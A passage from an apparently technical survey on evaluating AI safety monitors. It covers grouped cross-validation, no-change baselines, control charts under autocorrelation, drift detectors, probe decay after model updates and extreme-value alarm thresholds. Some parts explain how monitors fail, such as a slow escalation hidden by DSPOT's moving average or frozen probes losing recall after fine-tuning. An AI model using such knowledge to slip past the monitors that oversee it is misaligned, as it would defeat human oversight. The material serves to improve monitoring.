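Differences in how people move could explain part of the gap between random and grouped scores. Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, partly separated this effect from leakage, using recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. Random splits gave higher scores than splits by person, by about 10% without overlapping windows and 16% with them. Under splits by person, overlap did not improve scores, so its apparent benefit under random splits was leakage. The remaining 10% may mix leakage with real differences between people.

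The inflated scores came from nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees, which can memorize individual examples. Two simpler methods, which summarize each class by a few averages, scored about the same under either split. A linear probe is also a simple rule, but it weights thousands of activation entries. With 4,000 entries, it can fit any labelling of about 4,000 points in general position, so it can memorize which training conversations were harmful.

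### Records of one person

A classifier can also exploit records that are far apart in time if they come from the same person. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people and a test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten records. When the records are split at random, the classifier can identify each person by their speed and gets every diagnosis right. Its accuracy falls to chance when whole people are held out, because speed barely separates the patients from the healthy.

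Saeb and colleagues then tested real data, 10,299 windows of smartphone readings from 30 people doing six activities. With record-wise splits, the error was about 2% whether they used two people or thirty. With subject-wise splits, it fell from 27% with two people to between 7% and 9% with thirty. Only the subject-wise error shows that the classifier needs many people to learn from.

In a simulation, each measurement consisted mainly of a disease effect, a quirk fixed for each person, and noise that varied between records. With few people, larger quirks barely changed the record-wise error but sharply raised the subject-wise error. The classifiers' true error on ten new simulated people was close to the subject-wise estimate and far above the record-wise one. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to identify. These quirks play the same role as the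 baseline level of suspicion shared by all the turns of a conversation.

Record-wise splits were common. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors and found that 28 had used them. The median reported error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The papers covered different tasks, so this difference is weaker evidence than the experiment on a single dataset.

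### A dispute about what the split should test

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of two reviewers of that work and a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Max Little objected that similar records need not be dependent. If each record comes from a randomly chosen member of a fixed pool of people, each with their own distribution, the records are i.i.d. draws from a mixture and a random split is valid. Splitting by person would then put different distributions in the training and test sets and make the classifier look worse than it is. In speech data from people with Parkinson's disease, Little found an average serial correlation of only 0.06 within a person, while the distribution of the measurement differed for every person held out.

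This argument works for a classifier that will be used only on people from the training pool. Differences between people make new patients harder to classify, so a test for that use should include them. The low serial correlation doesn't justify the random split either. The calculation subtracts each person's own mean, so it can't rule out a baseline shared across each person's data, as with Schessl's counselling transcripts.

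Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, proposed matching the split to the intended use. A test for diagnosing new patients should hold out whole patients, while a test for forecasting a known patient's condition should hold out later measurements. Saeb and colleagues agreed and added that a record-wise split would let a classifier diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose.

Little was right that a grouped split can reveal one shortcut and miss others. If all the healthy subjects are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of disease and still pass a subject-wise test. A monitor has the same weakness if its harmful conversations all come from hired testers and its benign ones from ordinary users. Holding out whole conversations would not reveal that the monitor had learned to recognize the testers' style.

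### The equivalent groups for tokens and turns

For a monitor, tokens and turns correspond to the windows, and the conversation or user corresponds to the person. The right group depends on what will be new when the monitor runs:

| What will be new in use | What must stay on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| Conversations | Every token and turn of a conversation |
| Users | Every conversation from a user |
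| Tasks or attacks | Every conversation built from the same prompt, template or attack |
| Only the later work of known users | Earlier records for training, later ones for testing |

De Negri and colleagues keep all ten responses to a prompt together, as in the third row. The groups must be assigned before anyone cuts the text into chunks or chooses a threshold, because a threshold chosen on conversations also used in training has the same bias.

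Leaving a gap between training and test tokens is a poor substitute. Two sensor windows stop sharing readings once they are far enough apart, but a language model's activation can depend on any earlier token in its context. The activations at tokens 200 and 5,000 may both carry information about the opening request.

### Repeating the last label

Grouping prevents leakage between training and test data, but a score on ordered data can mislead even without leakage. The best-known case is the Electricity dataset, which has 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. Researchers had used the dataset in more than 40 experiments on concept drift before *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) tested a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label. This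 rule was right 85% of the time, while always predicting "down", the more common label, was right 58% of the time.

If the labels were independent, the no-change rule would succeed only when two separate draws happened to match, which has a probability of $0.58^2 + 0.42^2 = 0.51$. The rest of its success comes from persistence. For a series of two labels with shares $p$ and $q$ and lag-1 autocorrelation $r$, the chance that the next label repeats the last is

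$$p^2 + q^2 + 2pq\,r$$

An accuracy of 85% therefore implies an autocorrelation of about 0.7. The label changes at roughly one reading in seven, so the average run lasts about three and a half hours.

The dataset was a popular test for classifiers that adapt to drift. These classifiers often have a change detector that raises an alarm when the data seem to have changed, and they then restart on recent examples. Žliobaitė showed that a worthless detector can look good on this test. An example is a detector that raises alarms at random, paired with a classifier that only predicts the most common label since its last restart.

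Suppose the price has mostly fallen for months and now rises for seven readings in a row. Without alarms, the classifier wrongly predicts "down" all seven times. If an alarm happens to fire after the second reading, the classifier discards its long history, keeps only the latest label, "up", and gets the other five right. The alarm helps without detecting anything, because the latest label predicts the next one better than months of older labels do. Accuracy rises as random alarms become more frequent, from 58% with no alarms to 85% with an alarm after every reading, when the classifier becomes the no-change rule. On independent labels, alarms after every reading would instead lower accuracy from 58% to 51%.

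High accuracy on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a detector can find real changes. Detectors that assume independent values are prone to false alarms on persistent data, and here those alarms could even raise the accuracy. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017) describes one such detector.

Žliobaitė ran 11 trained classifiers on the data. Only two beat the no-change rule, and the better one reached 88.6% accuracy. Žliobaitė also collected 17 results from published papers, and 11 of them were below the no-change rule's accuracy.

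### Order alone can change the score

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to two other popular datasets. Forest Covertype records the type of forest on small squares of land, probably in an order that often places neighbouring squares next to each other. Poker-hand records five-card hands. The paper compared the no-change rule with Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, which was restarted whenever a drift detector found that its errors had increased. The no-change rule was more accurate on all three datasets: 85.33% against 81.23% on Electricity, 95.07% against 88.04% on Forest Covertype, and 74.51% against 61.96% on Poker-hand.

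Poker-hand is the most revealing case because it should have no temporal dependence. Each hand from a shuffled deck is independent of the last, and in the original dataset the no-change rule scores 43%, as independence predicts. The 75% score comes from a version distributed with MOA, a software package for data-stream research, in which the hands are in a different order. Souza and colleagues found no explanation for the reordering. It raised the no-change rule's score by 32 percentage points, although the mix of hands and the rules for classifying them stayed the same.

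### Kappa-Temporal

Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them*, introduced a score that takes the no-change rule as its zero point. It is now usually called Kappa-Temporal. If $p$ is the classifier's accuracy and $p_{\text{nc}}$ is the accuracy of the no-change rule on the same stream, then

$$\kappa_{\text{temp}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{nc}}}{1 - p_{\text{nc}}}$$

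A perfect classifier scores 1, one that matches the no-change rule scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. For Naive Bayes on Electricity, the formula gives $(0.8123 - 0.8533)/(1 - 0.8533) = -0.28$, so Naive Bayes makes 28% more errors than the no-change rule. Its scores are -1.43 on Forest Covertype and -0.49 on the reordered Poker-hand. The best classifier in Žliobaitė's own tests has a Kappa-Temporal of about 0.22 on Electricity.

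For example, in a hypothetical session of 100 turns, turns 61 to 80 are harmful. The no-change rule, starting from "benign", is wrong only at turns 61 and 81, so it is 98% accurate. A monitor that flags all 20 harmful turns and 5 benign ones is 95% accurate, so its Kappa-Temporal is $(0.95 - 0.98)/0.02 = -1.5$.

The monitor is still far more useful than the no-change rule, because it catches the harm at turn 61, while the rule can never catch the start of harm. The rule also needs the true label of the previous turn, which nobody supplies during a live session. Souza and colleagues make the same point about all classifiers that run without true labels, and regard Kappa-Temporal as only a partial remedy for unsuitable datasets. For a monitor, Kappa-Temporal is mainly useful as a warning that per-turn accuracy is not very informative when labels persist. A better test would measure how often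 the monitor catches the first harmful turn, or how many turns late it is.

Kappa-Temporal can also overstate a classifier's performance. If labels alternated at every step, the no-change rule would always be wrong, and the score would equal plain accuracy. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2015) recommends a combined performance measure that takes temporal dependence into account. It also warns against judging change detectors by classification accuracy when the data have such dependence.

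### Why drift looks like dependence

Drift and dependence are harder to distinguish when nobody knows when the distribution changed. Read (2018) argues in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* that any stream with drift also has temporal dependence. Let $C_t$ be 0 before a permanent change and 1 after it. Successive values of $C_t$ are dependent, because once $C_{t-1} = 1$, $C_t$ must also be 1. An observer cannot see $C_t$ directly and has to infer it from the data, so each example helps to predict the next.

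The argument depends on treating the time of the change as unknown. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of turns in the first half of a long stream and 30% in the second, with every flag drawn independently. Someone who knows where the halves meet can analyse them separately and will find no autocorrelation in either. If the halves are pooled, the change in rate alone produces an autocorrelation of about 0.06, almost the same between neighbouring turns as between turns 100 apart. Correcting the effective sample size would then widen the interval around an average rate of 20%, which is wrong for both halves.

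Souza and colleagues add that a statistically clear change may not matter for the task. If water temperature rises steadily, any two separate stretches of the record have different distributions, even if the change is too small to affect the fish under study. Position in a conversation also rises steadily, so a drift test that included it as an input would always find a difference between early and late turns, whether or not the later benign turns scored any higher.

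### Persistence as information

Persistence can mislead a test, but a classifier can also use it legitimately. Bifet and colleagues proposed a wrapper that adds temporal information, such as recent labels, to the inputs of an ordinary classifier. The classifier can then learn how much weight to give the last label and when the other inputs should override it. MOA's *temporal dependency in classification* page lists such a wrapper alongside the no-change rule and Kappa-Temporal, so researchers can use all three on the same stream.

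Read makes a similar case about adapting to drift. Restarting the classifier after each alarm removes outdated knowledge but leaves little data to learn from, so its predictions become less stable. Read prefers to keep adjusting the existing weights by gradient descent, because what the classifier learned before a gradual change is usually still partly right.

Giannini, D'Andrea and Della Valle (2025) deliberately build both problems into their tests. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, they write that existing streaming benchmarks lack the necessary temporal correlations. In one of their artificial streams, a point moves in a random walk and takes the most common of its last five raw labels, which makes labels persist. At set moments they switch the rule that produces the raw labels, sometimes to one that contradicts the old rule. Because they control both the persistence and the timing of the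 drift, they can tell which one a classifier is responding to. They also use real weather, air-quality and power records, with labels such as whether the temperature has risen since the last reading. A no-change baseline is as necessary for these records as it is for Electricity.

Most of these methods assume that the true label arrives before the next prediction. A safety monitor rarely has that feedback, so it must use its own earlier scores. Those scores can help it detect a harmful project that lasts many turns, but they can also make an early mistake persist, because a high score on a benign turn raises the next turn's score.

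## Control charts and drift detectors on autocorrelated measurements

An operator without the true labels can still watch a monitor's scores or daily flag rate for signs of change. Factories have used control charts for the same task since the 1920s, when the physicist Walter Shewhart drew the first ones. A control chart plots a measurement over time and signals when the measurement leaves limits set from earlier, normal data. Engineers call a process "in control" while its distribution stays the same, so any signal during that time is a false alarm.

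### Average run length when measurements are independent

A Shewhart chart has a centre line at the mean and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, each has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the limits. The average run length is the expected number of measurements up to the first alarm. For independent measurements, it is one divided by the chance of an alarm at each measurement, here 1/0.0027, or about 370. Run lengths vary widely, with half of all first false alarms arriving within 257 measurements and about a quarter within the first 100.

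A safety monitor usually needs only the upper limit, and dropping the lower one doubles the average gap between false alarms to about 740 measurements. If each measurement is one token, there is still a false alarm every page or two.

After a real change, the average run length measures delay. When the mean rises by one standard deviation, each measurement has a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, and the alarm takes 44 measurements on average. The cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) finds small, lasting shifts sooner because it adds up the evidence. Chin and Apley (2008), in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, give the one-sided version:

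$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + x_i - K)$$

Here $x_i$ is the deviation from the normal mean and $K$ is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing is wrong. The chart signals when $C_i$ exceeds a threshold $h$. With $K = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ standard deviations, a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the sum per measurement, so the chart signals after about ten measurements.

Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that the usual calculation of run length, for both false alarms and detection delays, assumes independent measurements. The error that autocorrelation introduces depends on how the engineer measured the spread.

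### True spread and short-term spread

Suppose first that the engineer sets the limits from the true long-run standard deviation. Autocorrelation then leaves the share of readings outside the limits at 0.27% but bunches them together. In a Gaussian autoregressive series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, a reading that follows one outside the limits has a 45% chance of being outside too. A new bunch begins only about once every 680 readings, so the average run length is longer than the 370 expected for independent readings.

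Engineers often estimate the spread from moving ranges instead, which are the absolute differences between neighbouring readings. *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts* (1994) recommends such a short-term estimate over the ordinary sample standard deviation. It has a real advantage: if the mean wandered while the engineer was collecting calibration data, the wandering would inflate the sample standard deviation but hardly affect the differences between neighbours. Positive autocorrelation, however, also makes neighbours alike. For a Gaussian series the moving ranges give the true standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the lag-1 autocorrelation, and the "three-sigma" limits move accordingly:

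| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Actual position of the limits, in true standard deviations | In-control readings outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 3.67 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 370 |
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 1 in 137 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 1 in 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 in 3 |

In simulations of small samples, Maragah and Woodall's *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart* found that positive autocorrelation caused extra false alarms, while negative autocorrelation made the limits wide enough to hide real shifts. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data*, a page from a statistics manual, illustrates the false alarms with 100 readings from a chemical process. The equivalent mistake for a monitor would be to set one limit for all conversations based on how much benign scores vary within a conversation, because baselines also differ between conversations.

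A CUSUM chart gives too many false alarms under positive autocorrelation even when the engineer knows the true spread, because errors in the same direction pile up in the sum. Richard Johnson and M. Bagshaw worked out by how much in 1974. Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, sets out their derivation. Take $K = 0$. Over many readings, the running total of deviations behaves like a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk. For a first-order autoregressive series with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of this walk grows by $\sigma^2(1+r)/(1-r)$ per reading. The CUSUM statistic is the height of the walk above its lowest point so far, which has the same distribution as the walk's absolute distance from zero. The expected time for that distance to reach $h$ is $h^2$ divided by the variance per reading:

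$$\text{average run length} \approx \frac{h^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

The last factor also shrinks the effective sample size of an average. A chart designed to give a false alarm every 500 readings would give one every 167 at $r = 0.5$ and every 26 at $r = 0.9$. The run length falls more sharply with a positive allowance. For $K = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ standard deviations, the Wiener approximation implies that it falls about eighteenfold at $r = 0.5$, compared with threefold when $K = 0$.

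### Charting the residuals

In 1988, Layth Alwan and Harry Roberts proposed fitting a time-series model to data from normal operation, using it to predict each reading from the earlier ones, and charting the prediction errors, or residuals. Wardell's *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes* studies this residual chart under the name Special-Cause Control chart. If the model is right, the residuals are uncorrelated, and for Gaussian data the ordinary limits again give a false alarm every 370 readings on average.

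A drawback of charting residuals is that the predictions adapt to a real shift. In an autoregressive series, the predicted deviation is $r$ times the last deviation. When the mean jumps by $d$, the first residual jumps by the full $d$. The next prediction includes $rd$ of the shift, so every later residual shifts by only $(1-r)d$. Chin and Apley call this forecast recovery.

With $r = 0.9$ and a shift of one standard deviation of the readings, the first residual shifts by 2.3 residual standard deviations and has a 24% chance of raising an alarm. Each later residual shifts by only 0.23 and has a 0.34% chance, barely above the 0.27% chance without a shift. A residual chart therefore takes about 223 readings on average to detect the shift, compared with 44 for independent data.

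Some of this delay is avoidable. Chin and Apley simulated charts of exponentially weighted averages, tuned to each shift and set to give a false alarm every 500 readings. On independent data, the chart took 5.5 readings to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. On an autoregressive series with $r = 0.9$, the same kind of chart applied to the residuals took 50 readings to detect a shift of 1.3 standard deviations and 29 to detect one of 1.7. A CUSCORE chart, which weights the residuals by the expected pattern of one large error followed by many small ones, cut those delays to 31 and 8. It was slightly slower than the weighted average for smaller shifts.

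Larsen and colleagues look for the same pattern within a moving window of recent residuals. In their simulations, this method detected shifts about as quickly as a well-tuned CUSUM chart and was more likely to identify when the shift happened. An operator could use that date to look for a cause, such as a new release.

Residual charts also depend on an accurate model. By Chin and Apley's formula, estimating $r$ as 0.89 when it is really 0.90 raises the variance of a chart tuned for small shifts by about 20%, causing more false alarms. Much larger errors in $r$ are likely with short conversations, as Schessl's simulations showed. A plain Shewhart chart of the residuals is far less sensitive to a small error in $r$.

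### Widening the limits

The other classical fix keeps the original readings and widens the limits. For the CUSUM chart with $K = 0$, the engineer multiplies $h$ by $\sqrt{(1+r)/(1-r)}$, which is 4.4 at $r = 0.9$. For a weighted average that gives the newest reading a weight of 0.2, the same autocorrelation requires limits 2.5 times as wide. The chart then shows the quantity people care about, which is easier to interpret than a residual, but a shift has to move the statistic further before the chart signals.

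Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, measure this loss separately from false alarms. Their chart tracks the ratio of two quantities, such as the pumpkin seeds and flaxseeds in boxes of muesli. Each plotted point averages several boxes whose weights are autocorrelated, and the points are far enough apart in time to be independent. They calculate the limits from the true model and hold the false-alarm run length at 200 throughout. With five boxes per point, a 1% fall in the ratio takes the following time to detect:

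| Autocorrelation between boxes | Average number of points to detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 |
| 0.1 | 23.1 |
| 0.7 | 59.7 |

At an autocorrelation of 0.7, the average of five boxes is only as precise as an average of 1.6 independent ones. In a simulated example with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the ratio rises by 2% after the tenth point. The chart with corrected limits signals at the fourteenth point. Narrower limits that ignore the autocorrelation would have signalled at the twelfth, but they also produce more false alarms on ordinary days.

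Which repair works better depends on how the disturbance enters the process. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* considers disturbances subject to the same inertia as the ordinary noise, and finds that a chart of the original observations can be effective at detecting them. A harmful project in a conversation may be such a disturbance, since earlier turns carry it forward. A changed model is closer to the sudden jump in the examples above.

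### Drift detectors that raise an alarm every day

Software teams monitor deployed classifiers with drift detectors, which compare recent inputs with a reference sample. A detector that runs once a day is a control chart with one point per day. When there is no drift, a correctly calibrated test at the 5% level gives a false alarm every 20 days on average.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted such alarms on Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 people described by 14 features. Each simulated run lasted 30 days, with one batch of 50 to 500 records a day and no drift, and Singh repeated every setting five times. The five detectors work as follows:

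- The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature into ten bins and sums, over the bins, the difference between the two samples' shares times the logarithm of their ratio. It raises an alarm above 0.2.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS) uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together.
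- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the new batch from the reference, and raises an alarm if it succeeds too well.

To measure sensitivity, Singh also phased in a shift in the age feature over ten days.

| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Share of drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
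| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

PSI does badly on small batches because its threshold doesn't change with batch size. With ten bins and no drift, sampling noise alone gives an average index of roughly $9/n$ per feature for a batch of $n$, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. MMD's low false-alarm count doesn't make it a useful detector, since it missed every shift Singh injected.

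Singh also tried the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, and writes that it substantially reduced false alarms but made the tests somewhat less sensitive. The published results don't support either claim. The corrected and uncorrected versions of KS, LSDD and MMD have identical false-alarm counts at every batch size, and Singh reports no detection rates for the corrected versions. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, but for 14 features it should be 0.0036. An uncorrected KS test on each of 14 independent features would raise at least one alarm on about half of all days, far more than Singh counted, so the software may have applied a correction in both versions.

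A Bonferroni correction makes the KS test less sensitive. For a batch of 200 and a much larger reference sample, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the gap between the distributions reaches 0.096. After correction for 14 features, the gap must reach 0.126, which is about 30% larger.

Each of Singh's daily batches was a random draw from the dataset, so the data were not autocorrelated and these false alarms came only from small batches and repeated testing. In conversations, correlation between turns would add to them. Suppose a daily batch of 200 turns comes from ten conversations of 20 turns, with a correlation of 0.3 between turns of the same conversation. The design effect is 6.7, as in the earlier example with conversations of that length. A test of the average score at a nominal 5% level that treats the turns as independent would then raise a false alarm on about 45% of days.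 A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests but not for dependence within each batch.

### Activation monitors after a model update

Some drift alarms are correct, and a change to the monitored model is an obvious cause. A probe is trained on one model's activations. Companies then compress that model or train it further, often without retraining the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained probes at six depths of the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and ran them on the same test prompts after each of twelve updates.

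The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small add-on to its weights, which a company can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA does the same for a quantized model.

| Update | Probe tests | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
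|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests of probes for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for the safe-or-unsafe distinction. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may partly explain the 57% figure.

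The information was usually still in the activations. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also restored the frozen probes' performance without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the probes to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUC, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

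These results don't show how often a frozen threshold would raise false alarms. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update raises every score equally. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 0.1% of them. An update that adds half a standard deviation to every score would raise the false-positive rate to about 0.5%. So even after quantization, which barely changed AUC, the old threshold may give a different false-positive rate. Duan did measure recall, the share of positive examples caught, at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. For the harmfulness probes, median recall across all updates fell by 10 percentage points.

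### Telling a lasting topic from a changed model

On a chart of daily average scores, a topic that stays popular for a week can look just like one of these updates. Suppose students in a five-day chemistry course start using the model on Monday, and their benign questions score a little high. The average rises and stays up, and a detector with a fixed reference may raise an alarm every day until the course ends. Those five alarms form one alarm cluster, and if the calibration data covered enough weeks like this one, they reflect dependence rather than drift. An operator who raised the monitor's threshold on Tuesday would miss more harmful requests for as long as the new threshold stayed in place.

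The size of the rise can't show whether topic or an update caused it, and it takes time to tell from its duration. If daily averages have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, a rise caused by topic takes about a week to fade by half, while one caused by an update stays. The limits for daily averages should at least be based on the spread between past days. Limits based on the spread of turns within a day, divided by the square root of the number of turns, are too narrow, much like those based on moving ranges, because they leave out changes in topic between days.

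A faster check is to keep a fixed set of conversations and rerun them through the model after each update, as Duan did with test prompts. The text is identical each time, so a change in topic cannot move the scores, and any rise beyond computational noise must come from the model or the monitor. An operator who knows when each update happens can run this check before release, without waiting for a chart to signal. The fixed set will not reveal a lasting new subject in the traffic, so the operator still needs to chart live scores.

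## Streaming anomaly detectors and the counting of clustered alarms

The three-sigma limits of a control chart assume a roughly normal distribution. A monitor's scores may have a much heavier upper tail, which is where the threshold has to go. Engineers who watch servers, networks and industrial sensors have the same problem. They also have to decide how to count thirty alarms that a detector raises in an hour for the same cause.

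### Setting a threshold from the tail

*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) introduced SPOT, which sets a threshold without assuming a distribution for the bulk of the data. Its main setting is $q$, the chance that a normal value crosses the threshold. If $q$ is 1 in 10,000 and there are only 1,000 calibration values, the right threshold probably lies above all of them, so SPOT has to extrapolate.

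It begins by placing a preliminary level $t$ at the 98th percentile of the calibration values, which leaves 20 values above it. By a theorem of extreme value theory, the amounts by which values exceed a high level approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, under weak conditions on the original data:

$$P(X - t > x \mid X > t) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

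Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\gamma$ sets how heavy the tail is. SPOT estimates both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

If $N_t$ of the $n$ values exceed $t$, the chance of exceeding some higher level is $N_t/n$ times the fitted tail probability. Setting this equal to $q$ and solving for the level gives the threshold:

$$z_q = t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right]$$

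With $t = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the threshold for 1 in 10,000 is about 12.0. With $\gamma$ close to zero, which makes the tail slightly lighter, the threshold would be 10.3.

After calibration, SPOT updates itself as values arrive. It flags a value above $z_q$ and leaves it out of the model. For a value between $t$ and $z_q$, it adds the excess to its list, refits the tail and recalculates the threshold. A value below $t$ only raises the count $n$.

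Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on series of 15,000 independent Gaussian values, where its threshold came close to the true one as data accumulated. They also used it to detect scans in network traffic, which raise the share of connection-opening packets in a 50-millisecond window. With $q$ at 1 in 10,000, it caught 86% of the malicious flows and flagged fewer than 4% of the benign ones. That 4% is a share of flows, whereas $q$ is a rate per window, because the test flagged every flow in a flagged window.

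### What a moving average repairs

Siffer and colleagues state their problem for i.i.d. observations and leave other data to future work. The likelihood, for example, multiplies the probabilities of the excesses as if each were an independent draw. If crossings of $t$ come in clusters of ten, the 20 excesses come from about two episodes, and the fitted tail mostly describes those two. More data would fix this, as long as the distribution stays the same.

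The false-alarm rate for sessions depends on both $q$ and how strongly crossings cluster, as in the earlier 1,000-token example. SPOT does not measure clustering, so more data would not turn $q$ into a false-alarm rate for sessions.

For streams that drift, Siffer and colleagues offer DSPOT, which subtracts the average of the last $d$ normal values from each new value and runs SPOT on the differences. This corrects for slow changes in the level of the scores but does little to reduce dependence unless the window $d$ is very short. For an autoregressive series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.90, the differences have an autocorrelation of 0.89 with a window of 50 values and 0.80 with a window of 10.

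DSPOT also assumes that the spread and shape of the differences stay constant. In a run on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, peaks rose above the trend for about 8,000 minutes and then mostly stopped. The upper threshold stayed high for the rest of the run because DSPOT keeps every peak. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent ones.

A sudden, lasting jump causes the opposite failure. DSPOT doesn't update its moving average with values it flags. If benign scores jump above the threshold and stay there, the average remains at its old level and the alarms never stop.

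The moving average can also hide harm. Suppose a user escalates slowly, so that the score climbs by 0.01 standard deviations per token. After 1,000 tokens the score has risen by ten standard deviations, but it is never more than about 0.26 standard deviations above the average of the last 50 tokens. The slow change that DSPOT removes may be what a safety monitor needs to detect.

### Thresholds that use the extremal index

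Li, Xie and Song (2016), in *Data-Driven Threshold Machine*, start from the quantity a session alarm needs: a threshold that the largest of $n$ dependent scores exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Their method has three stages:

1. Draw single values at random from the series, with replacement. The new series has the same distribution of values but no dependence between neighbours.
2. Use the values above a cutoff, such as the 99th percentile, to fit an extreme value distribution $G$, which describes the maximum of $n$ independent values.
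3. Return to the original order, estimate the extremal index $\theta$ (usually one divided by the average cluster size) from the gaps between crossings of the cutoff, and solve $G(x)^\theta = 1 - \alpha$ for the threshold $x$.

The third stage uses the mixture of short and long gaps described earlier and counts consecutive crossings as a gap of zero. For a long series, the best-fitting index is close to the share of gaps that are not zero. The monitor that flagged tokens 102, 103, 104, 107, 640 and 641 has five gaps, two of which contain unflagged tokens, so the estimate is about 0.4. This method needs no run length, whereas the runs estimator gave 0.33 or 0.5 depending on the run length chosen.

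To test it, Li and colleagues generated Gaussian series of 10,000 values and compared the distribution of the maximum estimated from one series with the distribution found by simulating 10,000 series. The two agreed closely for independent values, where the estimated index was 1.000, and for a series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.98, where it was 0.246. With an index of 0.246, the threshold that gives a 5% chance of any false alarm is one that an independent series of the same length would have a 19% chance of exceeding at least once.

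They also monitored a simulated network for a change in how densely its nodes were connected. Each score compared a sliding block of 50 snapshots with reference data, so neighbouring scores shared most of their data, and the estimated index was 0.306. For an average run length of 5,000, the method gave a threshold of 5.54, compared with 5.35 from repeated simulation. The detector caught the change.

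The results were less convincing for a search for dense groups in a random graph:

| Chance of a false alarm | Threshold from simulation | Threshold from the method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.00 | 13.71 |
| 5% | 12.00 | 14.50 |
| 3% | 13.00 | 14.64 |
| 1% | 13.00 | 14.55 |

Li and colleagues point out that the simulated thresholds are probably too low because they come from only 100 repetitions. The method's own threshold drops from the second-to-last row to the last, although the stricter limit on false alarms should raise it, so the estimation error must be at least as large as the real difference between those rows.

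*Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (Duwage and Wu, 2026) applies the same approach to windows that slide along a genome and count DNA fragments. In its simulations, the approach gave accurate false-alarm rates for smaller windows, while a permutation test stayed close to the intended rate in every setting.

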